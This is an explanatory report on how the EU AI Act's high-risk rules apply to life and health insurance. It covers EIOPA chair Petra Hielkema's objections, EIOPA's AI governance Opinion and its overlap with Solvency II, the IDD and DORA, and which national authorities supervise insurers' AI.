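# Petra Hielkema and EIOPA on how the EU AI Act applies to insurance

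## The AI Act's high-risk rule for life and health insurance and EIOPA's first objection

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) is the EU body that coordinates the national supervisors of insurers and occupational pension funds. It also advises the European Commission, and in that role publishes its letters to the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the national governments sit. EIOPA cannot make EU law, and the national supervisors enforce insurance rules against individual insurers. EIOPA exerts influence mostly through opinions, guidelines and letters. Petra Hielkema has chaired it since September 2021. In April 2026 EIOPA (2026) announced that the Council had extended her mandate, and her second five-year term began on 1 September 2026.

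The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and allows a longer list of "high-risk" uses only under conditions. One entry on that list covers AI used to assess people and set their premiums in life and health insurance. Hielkema argued against such an entry while the law was being negotiated, chiefly because EU insurance law already governs much of what insurers do with data and models.

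Three parts of that insurance and financial law are relevant. Solvency II governs insurers' capital, governance and risk management. The Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD) requires firms to design and sell insurance in the customer's interest. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs IT risk and technology suppliers across the financial sector.

### What point 5(c) covers

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. Insurance falls under access to essential services, along with credit scoring, public benefits and emergency calls. Under point 5(c), an AI system is high-risk if its provider intends it for risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. D'Ardis notes in *EIOPA consults on draft opinion on AI governance and risk management* that this is the only entry specific to insurance.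 Other entries can still apply to insurers. For example, an AI system that an insurer uses to recruit staff falls under the employment entry.

The legislators gave their reason in recital 58, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. According to the European Commission's summary in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), these systems can significantly affect a person's livelihood and, if badly designed or used, can infringe fundamental rights and have serious consequences for life and health, including financial exclusion and discrimination.

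The Commission published this draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the legislators' deadline of 2 February, and took comments until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission was due to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. The draft is not binding, but it is the best available indication of how national authorities will read point 5(c).

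The Commission reads "risk assessment and pricing" in Annex III as covering systems that do either, not only those that do both, since an assessment alone can end in a refusal. It takes risk assessment to mean evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, refuse or revoke cover, or on what terms, such as exclusions, deductibles and policy limits. It takes pricing to mean the methods and criteria that determine the premium. The entry also covers changes made to a policy's conditions after it is sold.

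The Commission draws the boundary between products and activities as follows.

| Product or activity | Under point 5(c)? | The Commission's ground |
|---|---|---|
| Life insurance | Yes | The classes of life insurance in Annex II of Solvency II |
| Accident and sickness cover | Yes | It usually pays for medical treatment |
| Private long-term care insurance | Yes | Its effect on livelihood and health resembles that of health insurance |
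| Personal pensions | Yes, with a qualification | They count so far as they can significantly affect livelihood in old age |
| Credit life insurance, which repays a loan if the borrower dies | Yes | It is life insurance, even though it also protects the loan |
| Motor and home insurance | No | They are neither life nor health insurance |
| Insurance-based investment products | No | The draft contains a bare exclusion without a reason |
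| Claims management in health insurance | No | It settles whether a claim is valid and how much to pay |
| Product design for life insurance | No | Nobody's individual risk profile is under evaluation |

Some of these distinctions will be awkward to apply. An insurance-based investment product is a policy whose payout depends at least partly on market movements. Many unit-linked life policies fit that description and also belong to the Solvency II classes that the Commission uses to define life insurance. The specific exclusion presumably takes precedence, but the draft does not make this explicit.

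Product design systems are even harder to classify. The Commission counts a system as high-risk if it predicts the yearly medical cost of a *risk group* and turns it into the premium for the group's members. It excludes a system that studies customer segments and recommends "pricing models suited to their profiles", as long as nobody uses it to assess or price individual cases. Both systems work on groups and differ in how directly their output becomes someone's premium, so an insurer could classify much of its modelling either way.

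Under the draft, the entry also applies to public-law health insurers. It includes private top-up cover in countries where the state provides universal health care. An underwriting system with a fraud detection feature stays high-risk unless that feature amounts to a separate system, because the exception for fraud detection applies to credit scoring but not to insurance.

An insurer also cannot leave the high-risk category by having a person make the final decision. In the Commission's view, the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. The AI Act exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk because, for example, they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare an assessment. But an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal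 data to evaluate things about a person, including their health and behaviour. A model that scores an applicant's medical history and habits very likely fits that definition. Splitting the work between several models does not avoid the classification either, because the Commission treats components that jointly influence an individual decision as one system.

### What the classification requires, and from when

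The AI Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. An insurer that builds its own underwriting model is both. The provider's duties, in the amended text that a law firm has marked up as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), are these:

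- Run a risk management process over the system's whole lifetime. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, tests the system against measures fixed in advance, and reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level.
- Examine the training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. The data must be sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible.
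- Write technical documentation before the system goes into use, keep it for ten years, and build the system so that it logs events automatically.
- Give deployers instructions that set out the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people.
- Design the system so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it.
- Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

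The provider must also have a quality management system, carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register the system in an EU database. Providers of insurance systems do the conformity assessment themselves. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can require assessment by an outside body.

Article 26 gives deployers a shorter list of duties. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check that the input data they control are relevant, monitor the system's operation and keep its logs. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them.

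Article 27 also requires companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Most other private companies do not have to do one. Before first using an AI system, the insurer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, which groups of people it is likely to affect and what specific harm they might suffer. The insurer must also set out its arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then reports the result to the market surveillance authority, the national authority that checks compliance with the AI Act.

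Insurers were originally due to meet the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Parliament and Council of the EU moved the start for all Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They said technical standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly. The standards are still delayed. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

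If an insurer puts a life underwriting model into service before 2 December 2027, it can keep using the model without meeting the high-risk duties until it makes a significant change to the design. Insurers refit pricing models as new claims data come in, and it is unclear whether a routine refit counts as a significant change. For banks' credit-scoring models, the Commission points to the definition of a material change in the bank capital rules, but its draft contains no equivalent for insurers. If routine refits do not count, many older models would remain exempt from the high-risk duties for years.

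### Hielkema's objection

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not list insurance as high-risk. By mid-2022 the legislators were considering listing it. In *EIOPA letter to co-legislators on the Artificial Intelligence Act*, dated 4 July 2022, Hielkema (2022) asked them not to do so yet. She wrote to Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible; Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the Parliament's negotiations; and Zbyněk Stanjura, finance minister of the Czech Republic, which had just taken over the Council presidency.

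The letter opens by supporting the law's aims. Its central request is that insurance uses stay off the list "at this stage". Under this proposal, the AI Act would note that AI matters in insurance and leave the detail to insurance legislation. A comprehensive impact assessment could later establish whether any insurance use belonged on the list.

Part of Hielkema's case was that insurers had worked with data and mathematical models for decades, and that supervisors had experience overseeing this work. In EIOPA's 2019 review of motor and health insurance, 31% of the participating insurers already used AI. She also argued that a general law would miss ways in which insurance differs from other sectors. Actuaries oversee certain pricing and underwriting systems, a check that other sectors lack. Insurers may also legally use some data, such as a customer's age or disability, that companies in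 some other sectors may not use to set prices.

In the rest of the letter, Hielkema made some drafting points and fallback requests in case the legislators listed insurance anyway. She wanted a narrower definition of AI that left out the traditional statistical models insurers have long used for pricing. She wanted specific requirements only for the lines of insurance that matter for fundamental rights, focused on systems that affect large numbers of natural persons rather than corporate clients. She asked for a narrow definition of claims management, which was evidently a candidate for the list at the time. She also asked for cross-references to insurance law, like those the draft already had for banks, so that an insurer would not need a second quality management system on top of its Solvency II governance.

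The Council nevertheless put insurance on the high-risk list in the negotiating position it adopted on 6 December 2022. The same day, Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, complained in *Insurers criticise inclusion of sector in AI Act high-risk list* (2022) that, apart from one restricted entry on digital infrastructure, insurance was the only sector the Council had added without a proper analysis or impact assessment. The complaint was close to what Hielkema had asked for five months earlier. It is a fair point about procedure, though it leaves open what an assessment would have found.

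Hielkema returned to the subject in an article for Insurance Europe's 2022–2023 annual report. By then the legislators were specifically considering life and health pricing, and Hielkema acknowledged in *Acting on AI* that it might be "finally included". She still held that insurance uses should not count as high-risk "at this stage". She thought the Council had improved the definition of AI but that it was still too broad, and asked for one centred on machine learning and similar methods. As an example, she cited the models insurers use to calculate their required capital, which supervisors already approve. She argued that these models pose no risk of discrimination because they run on non-personal data. She also asked for a greater role for EIOPA on the new European Artificial Intelligence Board.

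The article was more specific than the letter about existing law. Under Solvency II, and in particular Delegated Regulation 2015/35, insurers already follow detailed rules on data quality, model validation and calibration, documentation and record-keeping. Hielkema wrote that these rules "clearly overlap" with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and that legislators should avoid the duplication.

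Two things in her own texts weaken this argument. First, she conceded in the letter that AI was not widely used when the EU adopted Solvency II and the IDD, so neither accounts for its specific features. She proposed EIOPA guidance as the remedy, and noted that the governance principles EIOPA's expert group produced in 2021 were non-binding. Such guidance helps an applicant who suspects unfair treatment less than a regulation would. Second, if the capital models in her example are harmless because they use no personal data about the people affected, then underwriting models, which do use such data, need a different defence.

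### The consumer's side

Supporters of the classification can start from the concern in recital 58 that a wrong or biased assessment can leave a person without cover, or with cover they cannot afford. Article 7 of the AI Act has a more detailed test, with eleven criteria that the Commission must weigh when it considers adding a use to Annex III. The legislators wrote point 5(c) themselves, so nobody had to apply these criteria to it, but they are a reasonable way to judge it.

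The case for listing life and health insurance as high-risk looks strong on several of the eleven criteria the Commission must consider. The AI systems process health data, which EU law puts among the special categories of personal data. If an insurer scores every applicant with the same model, an applicant cannot realistically opt out. The insurer knows far more than the applicant about how it reached the result, and some applicants are vulnerable because of age or illness. A refusal may also be hard to reverse in time, for instance when somebody needs life cover for a mortgage. Hielkema's strongest argument falls under only one of the eleven criteria, which is how far existing EU law already prevents the harm.

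Relying on Solvency II is also difficult because its rules on data and models serve mainly to keep insurers able to pay claims. A model can be well validated, well documented and good for the insurer's solvency, and still treat some group of applicants unlawfully. The AI Act requires the provider to look for that problem in the data and the deployer to consider in advance whom the system might harm. These duties give consumers additional but limited protection. The high-risk classification does not forbid insurers to charge more for higher risk or change which personal characteristics they may lawfully take into account.

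### What the legislators accepted

Parliament and Council did not grant Hielkema's main request. They kept life and health insurance on the high-risk list in the final law of 2024, without the prior impact assessment she had wanted.

The Act did not adopt her definition of AI either. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The system "may" adapt after deployment, so a model that stays fixed in use can still qualify, and the article does not exclude traditional insurance models. The Act also largely did not grant her request that the European supervisory authorities and national supervisors have a stronger say over the criteria for high-risk uses in finance. The Commission writes the guidelines on classification, after consulting the AI Board, and can amend the list of high-risk uses.

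Several of the fallback requests did better. Annex III leaves out claims management, and its insurance entry covers only two lines of business and only natural persons. Under Recital 58, systems for calculating insurers' capital requirements should not count as high-risk. Under Article 17, a financial institution that complies with the governance rules in EU financial services law satisfies most of the duty to have a quality management system. The exceptions are risk management, monitoring after the system goes into use, and the reporting of serious incidents. It is impossible to tell from the texts how far her letter brought about any of this, since insurers were also pressing the legislators.

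Hielkema wanted insurance kept off the high-risk list until an assessment justified adding it. Now that it is listed, the Commission may remove a use under Article 7 only if the use no longer poses significant risks and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection in EU law. Her argument about existing insurance rules could still count, but it would now have to justify taking insurance off the list. When the legislators reopened the AI Act in 2026, they postponed the high-risk duties by sixteen months and left the list, in Annex III, unchanged.

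## How the AI Act fits with Solvency II, the IDD and DORA

An insurer's AI systems fall under Solvency II, the IDD and DORA whether or not the AI Act classes them as high-risk. For a high-risk system, the insurer must follow both sets of rules, though the AI Act lets it meet some duties through its existing governance. For most other systems, the AI Act adds little beyond transparency duties, such as telling customers they are dealing with an AI system. Most of the rules for these systems come from insurance and financial law, and in August 2025 EIOPA set out how supervisors should apply it.

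### What existing governance covers for high-risk systems

The AI Act limits duplication in two ways. For some duties, it treats compliance with financial services law as compliance with the AI Act. For others, the firm still has to produce the AI Act material but can keep it with its existing records. The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's mark-up, except for Article 72, where it follows the law as adopted in 2024.

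| Duty | Relief for a regulated financial firm | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Compliance with financial governance rules satisfies most of it | Risk management, monitoring after launch, procedures for reporting serious incidents |
| Technical documentation (Article 18) | The firm keeps it with the records that financial law requires | Writing it to the AI Act's specification |
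| Logs (Article 19 for providers, Article 26 for deployers) | The firm keeps them with the same records | Building a system that logs events, and normally keeping the logs for at least six months |
| Monitoring by the deployer (Article 26) | Compliance with financial governance rules satisfies it | Probably the duties to suspend a risky system and report serious incidents |
| Monitoring by the provider after launch (Article 72) | The firm may build it into an existing monitoring system that protects people equally well | The content of the monitoring and the plan for it |

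The relief on quality management is the most valuable, but an insurer cannot rely on its Solvency II policies alone. Article 17 requires firms using this relief to take into account the AI Act's technical standards, including the one already published on quality management.

Financial firms get no equivalent relief from the other high-risk duties, including bias checks, conformity assessment and registration. The 2026 amendments did make the fundamental rights impact assessment somewhat easier by letting an insurer refer to, or copy from, the impact assessment it has already done under data protection law. No such provision exists for assessments under Solvency II or the IDD.

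The legislators went further in reducing duplication for AI in products already covered by certain EU product-safety laws. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit AI Act requirements because those laws give equal or better protection. This mechanism does not cover Annex III systems, though Hielkema's argument about duplication would support a similar one for insurance.

The relief also depends on who provides the system. A software company that sells an underwriting model to insurers is usually not a financial institution, so it needs the full quality management system. The insurer that buys the model is only a deployer, unless it puts its own name on the model or substantially modifies it. An insurer also becomes a provider if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose AI system to assessing life insurance applicants.

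### When a capital model becomes high-risk

Solvency II requires insurers to hold capital against unexpected losses. They calculate the amount with a standard formula or, if their supervisor approves, their own internal model. Recital 58 of the AI Act excludes capital models from the high-risk category. The European Commission's draft guidelines limit this exclusion to models with no other purpose that the Act lists as high-risk. If an insurer also intends the model to assess or price individuals for life or health cover, the model is high-risk, even if its main purpose is to calculate capital.

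Solvency II encourages insurers to use their capital models widely. Under the "use test" in Article 120, an insurer must show that its internal model plays an important role in how it governs the business. The Commission considers that passing this test does not by itself make a model high-risk. If an insurer runs separate systems for capital and pricing and feeds the output of one into the other, only the pricing system is high-risk.

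It can be hard to tell whether an insurer has one system or two. The Commission wants providers and authorities to decide case by case, based on hardware, software, objectives, inputs, outputs and interfaces. Its draft also says that providers cannot avoid classification by splitting a system. Suppose a capital model estimates how much capital each age group of life customers ties up, and a pricing model adds the cost of that capital to each premium. The draft's passage on capital models suggests that the first model stays outside the high-risk category, but the rule on splitting could bring it in because both models affect the premium. The Commission's examples on this point all concern banks, so insurers have to reason by analogy.

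### EIOPA's Opinion on all other AI

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, issued on 6 August 2025 in Hielkema's name, covers AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. EIOPA addressed it to national supervisors, and it concerns insurers and intermediaries such as brokers. EIOPA issued it under its legal mandate to build consistent supervision across the EU.

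This kind of opinion is not binding, and supervisors do not have to declare whether they comply with it, as they must for EIOPA's formal guidelines. But EIOPA plans to examine supervisors' practices two years after publication, which gives them a reason to follow it.

EIOPA left high-risk systems out of its Opinion to avoid "regulatory complexities and overlaps". But Solvency II and the IDD also apply to those systems, and overlap most with the AI Act there. The Opinion therefore explains how insurance law applies to a life insurer's chatbot, but not to its underwriting model.

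For the systems it covers, EIOPA proposes a two-step test. The insurer first assesses each system's likely impact on customers. It considers how much data the system processes and how sensitive the data are, how many customers it affects and whether any are vulnerable, how autonomously it acts, and whether it is customer-facing or only supports internal work. Some criteria are specific to insurance, such as whether the cover is compulsory or important for financial inclusion. The insurer also considers possible effects on its own finances, business continuity, legal obligations and reputation.

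In the second step, the insurer chooses governance measures in proportion to that impact. EIOPA expects very little for systems with minimal impact. One measure can partly make up for another. For example, if nobody can fully explain how a system that processes text or images reached its output, and there is no suitable alternative, the insurer may compensate with stronger data governance or human oversight.

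EIOPA groups its expectations into six areas and cites existing law for each. Its sources include two Commission regulations with more detailed rules: Delegated Regulation 2015/35 under Solvency II, and Delegated Regulation 2017/2358, on product design and distribution, under the IDD.

| Area | Existing law | What EIOPA expects |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and ethics | IDD, Article 17: act honestly, fairly and in customers' best interests | Make reasonable efforts to remove bias, monitor outcomes, give customers a way to complain |
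| Data | Solvency II, Article 82; Regulation 2015/35, Article 260; Regulation 2017/2358, Article 6 | Use complete, accurate and appropriate data for training and testing, and document their limits |
| Records | Regulation 2015/35, Article 258; Regulation 2017/2358, Article 9 | Record data and modelling methods so that others can trace and reproduce the results |
| Explanation | IDD, Article 20; Regulation 2015/35, Article 258; Regulation 2017/2358, Article 8 | Explain the whole system to supervisors and auditors; on request, tell customers in plain language how AI influenced a decision that materially affects them |
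| Human oversight | Solvency II, Article 46; Regulation 2015/35, Article 258; Regulation 2017/2358, Article 7 | Make the board responsible for AI use overall, assign roles to compliance, audit and actuarial staff, train them |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Solvency II, Article 46; Regulation 2015/35, Article 258; DORA, Articles 6 to 12 | Measure performance, detect deterioration, protect against manipulation, keep fallback plans |

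EIOPA's expectation of fallback plans for AI follows naturally from DORA, which already requires business continuity plans. Its expectation on data has a looser basis in the law. Article 82 of Solvency II concerns the data used to calculate technical provisions, the money an insurer sets aside for its obligations to policyholders, but EIOPA applies the same standards of completeness, accuracy and appropriateness to training data for any AI system in scope.

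Article 20 of the IDD is about giving customers the information they need to choose a product, but EIOPA also wants insurers to explain any AI-influenced decision that materially affects a customer, which could include a rejected claim. General duties to treat customers fairly can support that, but supervisors have to interpret those duties as covering such explanations.

### Will expectations become obligations?

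EIOPA maintains that the Opinion creates no new requirements. Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, doubted this when it commented on the draft in May 2025. In its *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025), it argued that the repeated word "should" could lead supervisors to treat expectations as obligations. It asked EIOPA to name the legal source of each element, and either delete anything without one or label it as a suggestion. It also mentioned the risk of two authorities supervising the same insurer's AI. The Actuarial Association of Europe was more positive. In its *EIOPA Consultation* (2025), it said the draft avoided unnecessary additional requirements, though it wanted a clearer boundary between AI and traditional actuarial models.

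EIOPA accepted several of Insurance Europe's points on the draft in its *Consultation Paper on Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management* (2025). In the draft, EIOPA wanted training data "free of bias", which the federation said was unrealistic because some bias only becomes visible once a model is running. In the final text, EIOPA asks for reasonable efforts to remove bias. It now expects audits of outcomes and fairness metrics only "where appropriate", and it added the distinction between customer-facing and internal systems to the impact test. It also changed "should" to "could" in saying that insurers keep the records listed in the annex, and it states that the annex is not prescriptive.

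The federation wanted systems bought from vendors to be exempt from the expectation to keep records of training data, since an insurer often cannot see those data. EIOPA agreed only in part. It still holds the insurer responsible for every system it uses, but if a vendor's intellectual property rights limit access to information, the insurer can respond with contract clauses, external audits or its own testing.

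The federation also wanted EIOPA to drop the examples of fairness metrics, because they had no specific connection to insurance. EIOPA kept them and added a warning. One of the metrics, demographic parity, requires an insurer to make favourable decisions at equal rates across groups. If one group has higher expected claims, an insurer that accepts or rejects applicants according to risk will usually fail that test. Actuarial fairness requires only that customers with the same risk pay the same price. EIOPA acknowledges the conflict and lets each insurer choose, so two insurers could judge similar models by incompatible standards.

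EIOPA did not accept the request about legal sources. The final Opinion still cites several provisions at the start of each area and lists expectations without matching them to specific provisions. It also still uses the word "should" throughout. Insurance Europe wanted more flexibility on explanations for generative AI. EIOPA added the condition that there be no suitable alternative.

The federation's worry therefore still has some basis. A supervisor cannot penalise an insurer for departing from the Opinion itself, but it can decide that an insurer without adequate records of a pricing model, for example, has breached the binding duty behind the Opinion's expectation. The insurer can argue that its approach is proportionate, and the final text supports that argument more than the draft did.

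### Three systems at one insurer

An insurer might build three machine-learning systems. The first prices term life cover, which pays out only if the customer dies within a fixed period. The second prices motor cover, and the third sorts health insurance claims into those to pay quickly and those to examine more closely.

The life model is high-risk, and the insurer is both its provider and its deployer. Once the high-risk duties apply, the insurer's existing governance will satisfy the deployer's monitoring duty and most of the duty to have a quality management system. The insurer will still have to assess the model's conformity, register it, carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment and tell applicants that it uses the model. Solvency II, the IDD and DORA also apply, but EIOPA's Opinion does not.

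The motor model is not high-risk under the AI Act, but it would probably rank as high-impact under EIOPA's test, because motor liability cover is compulsory in the EU and the model affects what large numbers of people pay. The insurer should therefore keep good records, monitor outcomes and look for unlawful proxies, meaning factors that stand in for forbidden ones. EIOPA cites the Commission's guidance on sex discrimination in insurance, which allows insurers to price motor cover by engine size even if men on average drive more powerful cars. They may not price it by the driver's size or weight, because men are commonly taller and heavier. Much of what the insurer should do resembles the AI Act's requirements for the life model, but the motor model does not need a conformity assessment, registration or a fundamental rights assessment.

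The claims tool is also outside the high-risk category, since the European Commission's draft excludes claims management. If it only orders the files and staff assess every claim in full, fairly light governance may be enough. If it can reject claims on its own, it needs stricter governance because of its autonomy, the health data involved and the likely presence of vulnerable customers. The tool would become high-risk if the insurer also meant to use the results to revise or revoke customers' cover, because the Commission counts that as risk assessment. The AI Act's categories do not always match the possible harm, since a wrongly delayed payment for treatment could hurt a customer more than a somewhat inflated life premium.

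### Hielkema's case and the generative AI survey

Hielkema (2025) argued in *Supervision of AI*, a speech given on 16 September, that the high-risk duties should not be new to insurers, because Solvency II and the IDD "have the same expectations". She said that AI in insurance had always been regulated and that the Opinion did not add regulation. But in *Scaling AI in insurance* (2025), a magazine article dated the next day, EIOPA wrote that the AI Act "adds a new compliance layer" and called for coordination to avoid an excessive burden, particularly on smaller firms.

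The article is closer to the law, because Solvency II and the IDD share the AI Act's broad aims on governance, data and fair treatment but do not require a fundamental rights impact assessment or registration in an EU database of AI systems. In 2022 Hielkema used the overlap to argue for keeping insurance off the high-risk list, but by 2025 she was using it to reassure insurers about being on the list.

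Hielkema warned that insurance AI systems trained on historical data could repeat past discrimination, and that very precise pricing could break up the pool of customers who share risks. She cited a survey in which 24% of EU consumers did not trust insurers to use their personal data ethically.

In *Supervising innovation in insurance*, a speech in Vienna on 15 April 2026, Hielkema (2026) discussed generative AI, which produces text, images or code. She used the results of a survey that EIOPA (2026) had published on 2 February. The 347 insurers that responded, from 25 countries, represent an estimated 80% of EU premiums, according to *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), a summary by the consultancy iason. About 65% said they already used generative AI. Another 23% planned to adopt it within three years, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026).

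Most uses were still at the proof-of-concept stage, so the 65% figure makes adoption sound more advanced than it was. Internal tools, such as those for extracting data from invoices or medical reports, made up 64% of reported uses, and customer-facing tools such as chatbots made up 36%. In Vienna, Hielkema said more than a third of firms were developing customer-facing applications. She seems to have misread the 36% as a share of firms, since the two percentages add up to 100 and DLA Piper also treats the 64% as a share of uses.

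EIOPA also found that 49% of the insurers had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023. At least 16% of the sample must therefore use generative AI without such a policy. This does not necessarily breach EIOPA's expectations, since the Opinion lets insurers rely on existing risk management policies if those policies reflect the Opinion's principles.

Insurers mostly bought finished products or built on other companies' models. Hielkema called managing these suppliers "critical", and DORA already regulates it. But an insurer that builds on a large commercial model is unlikely to get the model's training data, so the federation's objection about record-keeping is strongest for these models.

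The insurers named false output as the main risk of generative AI. Hielkema gave the example of a chatbot that wrongly tells a customer that a policy covers some type of damage. EIOPA's expectations on testing and oversight directly address such errors.

They are less helpful with her other example, motor insurance priced from data on how people drive. Such a system can reward a careful young driver, but it can also price out someone who drives late at night because of shift work, and the model may be accurate in both cases. Under EIOPA's test, the effect on access to insurance is a reason for stronger governance, but the Opinion sets no limit on how finely an insurer may divide its customers by risk.

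## Which authority supervises insurers' AI

Insurance supervisors enforce Solvency II and the IDD, while market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act. A country can give both jobs to the same body, and the AI Act makes that the default for life and health insurance pricing. But the authority examines different things and can order different measures in each job.

### Checking a system and checking a firm

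The AI Act takes its method of enforcement from EU product safety law. An insurer that builds an underwriting model declares that the model complies and puts it into use without needing a licence. The authority may check later, for instance after a complaint or a serious incident, whether that particular model meets the Act's requirements and whether it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's mark-up, the authority can demand the documentation and the training data, and in limited cases the source code. It can order the provider to correct or withdraw the system.

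An insurance supervisor licenses insurers, monitors their capital and governance from year to year, and checks how they treat customers. It may also examine a pricing model, but mainly to find out whether premiums will cover claims, whether management controls its risks, and whether customers get suitable products.

BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, is now also responsible for surveillance under the AI Act. Jens Obermöller, who heads BaFin's department for cyber risk and technology, says in Fiedler's *KI verlässt das Innovationslabor* (2026) that the Act's mandate is surveillance and not supervision. BaFin plans to review a sample of firms' AI systems rather than every one, according to Retail Banker International. An insurer therefore cannot assume that BaFin has approved a model because it has not objected to it.

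### The default in Article 74

Article 74(6) makes the national financial supervisor the market surveillance authority for an AI system if the system is high-risk, a regulated financial institution provides or uses it, and that provision or use is directly connected with the institution's financial services. A life insurer's pricing model meets all three conditions. The insurer's recruitment system is also high-risk, but it is not directly connected with providing insurance. A chatbot that answers questions about policies is directly connected but usually not high-risk, so Article 74(6) usually does not determine who checks it.

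Article 74(7) lets a member state choose another authority "in appropriate circumstances", provided it ensures coordination. The paragraph does not define appropriate circumstances or adequate coordination, so governments have wide discretion. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change either paragraph.

Researchers at SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, contrast Spain, which created a new AI authority, with France, which relied on existing ones. A country that creates a new AI authority can still leave the supervision of insurers' AI to its financial supervisors.

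### Germany and Ireland

Germany and Ireland both gave insurers' high-risk pricing systems to the financial supervisor, but they organised the rest differently.

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, as the German government acknowledged in its bill to the Deutscher Bundestag. Germany's law entered into force almost a year late, on 29 July 2026. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, makes BaFin responsible for AI systems that insurers under its supervision provide or use in direct connection with regulated financial activity.

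The German provision, unlike Article 74(6), also covers AI systems that are not high-risk, so BaFin can check whether an insurer's chatbot tells customers they are dealing with AI. BaFin started by supervising transparency duties like this one and the AI Act's bans. Fiedler reports that it will add the high-risk duties in December 2027.

The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as telecoms and energy, is the market surveillance authority wherever the law does not name another one, including for insurers' recruitment systems. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) also announced that it is Germany's single contact point for the AI Act and receives complaints. It must forward a complaint about a life insurance pricing model to BaFin and tell the complainant that it has done so.

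The German law excludes insurance intermediaries licensed under trade law, such as brokers, from BaFin's AI supervision, so the Bundesnetzagentur supervises them instead. If a broker runs its own AI tool to pre-assess applicants for life cover, the Bundesnetzagentur would check that tool, while BaFin would check the insurer's model for the same applicants. To keep the authorities consistent, the law sets up a centre at the Bundesnetzagentur. The centre supports the authorities on complex decisions when they ask and works towards uniform answers to general legal questions, but its listed tasks do not include overruling BaFin.

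Ireland designated its authorities earlier, in a 2025 statutory instrument, according to the law firm Matheson's *Irish Government publishes the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*. Matheson says existing bodies will oversee AI in their own fields, including the Central Bank of Ireland, which supervises Irish insurers. The Department of Enterprise's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), an outline published in February, devoted a separate chapter to the Central Bank as the authority for regulated financial services.

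The Bill followed on 17 June. Under it, a new AI Office of Ireland would coordinate the national authorities and act as the single contact point. The February outline would also have made the office a market surveillance authority, but the government dropped that role, as the law firm William Fry explains in *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role*. In Germany, by contrast, the coordinating body also enforces the AI Act.

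The Bill would let the Central Bank use its existing sanctions procedure for breaches of the AI Act, according to The Anglo-Celt's *Smyth welcomes new Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill*. Irish insurers would then face a familiar process. The lower house of parliament had scheduled its debate on the Bill's principles for 24 June 2026, according to the Oireachtas' *Bill Digest Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). The Central Bank's designation does not depend on the Bill because it rests on the 2025 instrument.

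### One life pricing model, two examinations

Insurance Europe (2025) warned of dual supervision in countries where one authority checks insurers against the AI Act and another against insurance law. It asked EIOPA to explain how supervisors would manage the overlaps.

Suppose a country uses Article 74(7) to put a general AI authority in charge of life insurance pricing models. An insurer there prices term life cover with a model that includes the applicant's postcode, because people in some districts die younger on average. The AI authority finds that postcode is closely correlated with ethnic origin, a ground on which EU law forbids discrimination, and that the insurer never tested the model for this. It orders the insurer to correct the model.

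The insurance supervisor, by contrast, asks how the insurer will prevent a shortfall without using postcode. Solvency II requires premiums for new life business to be sufficient, on reasonable actuarial assumptions, to meet the insurer's commitments. Postcode made the estimate of future claims more accurate. Without it, the insurer will charge too little in some districts and too much in others, and may lose the customers it overcharges.

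The insurer can satisfy both authorities by raising its average premium or by replacing postcode with factors that predict mortality more directly, such as smoking. But it has to explain the same model to both, possibly by different deadlines, and the authorities may disagree about what counts as appropriate data or adequate human oversight.

A single authority would remove much of this duplication. It would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for equal treatment, and it would do so internally, where outsiders may find the decision harder to see. The data protection authority could still examine how the insurer uses health data.

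### The AI Office's exclusive competence

The European Commission enforces part of the AI Act itself, through its AI Office. In the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council of the EU rewrote Article 75 to make the AI Office exclusively responsible for two groups of systems:

- AI systems built on a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system.
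- AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, or are one themselves.

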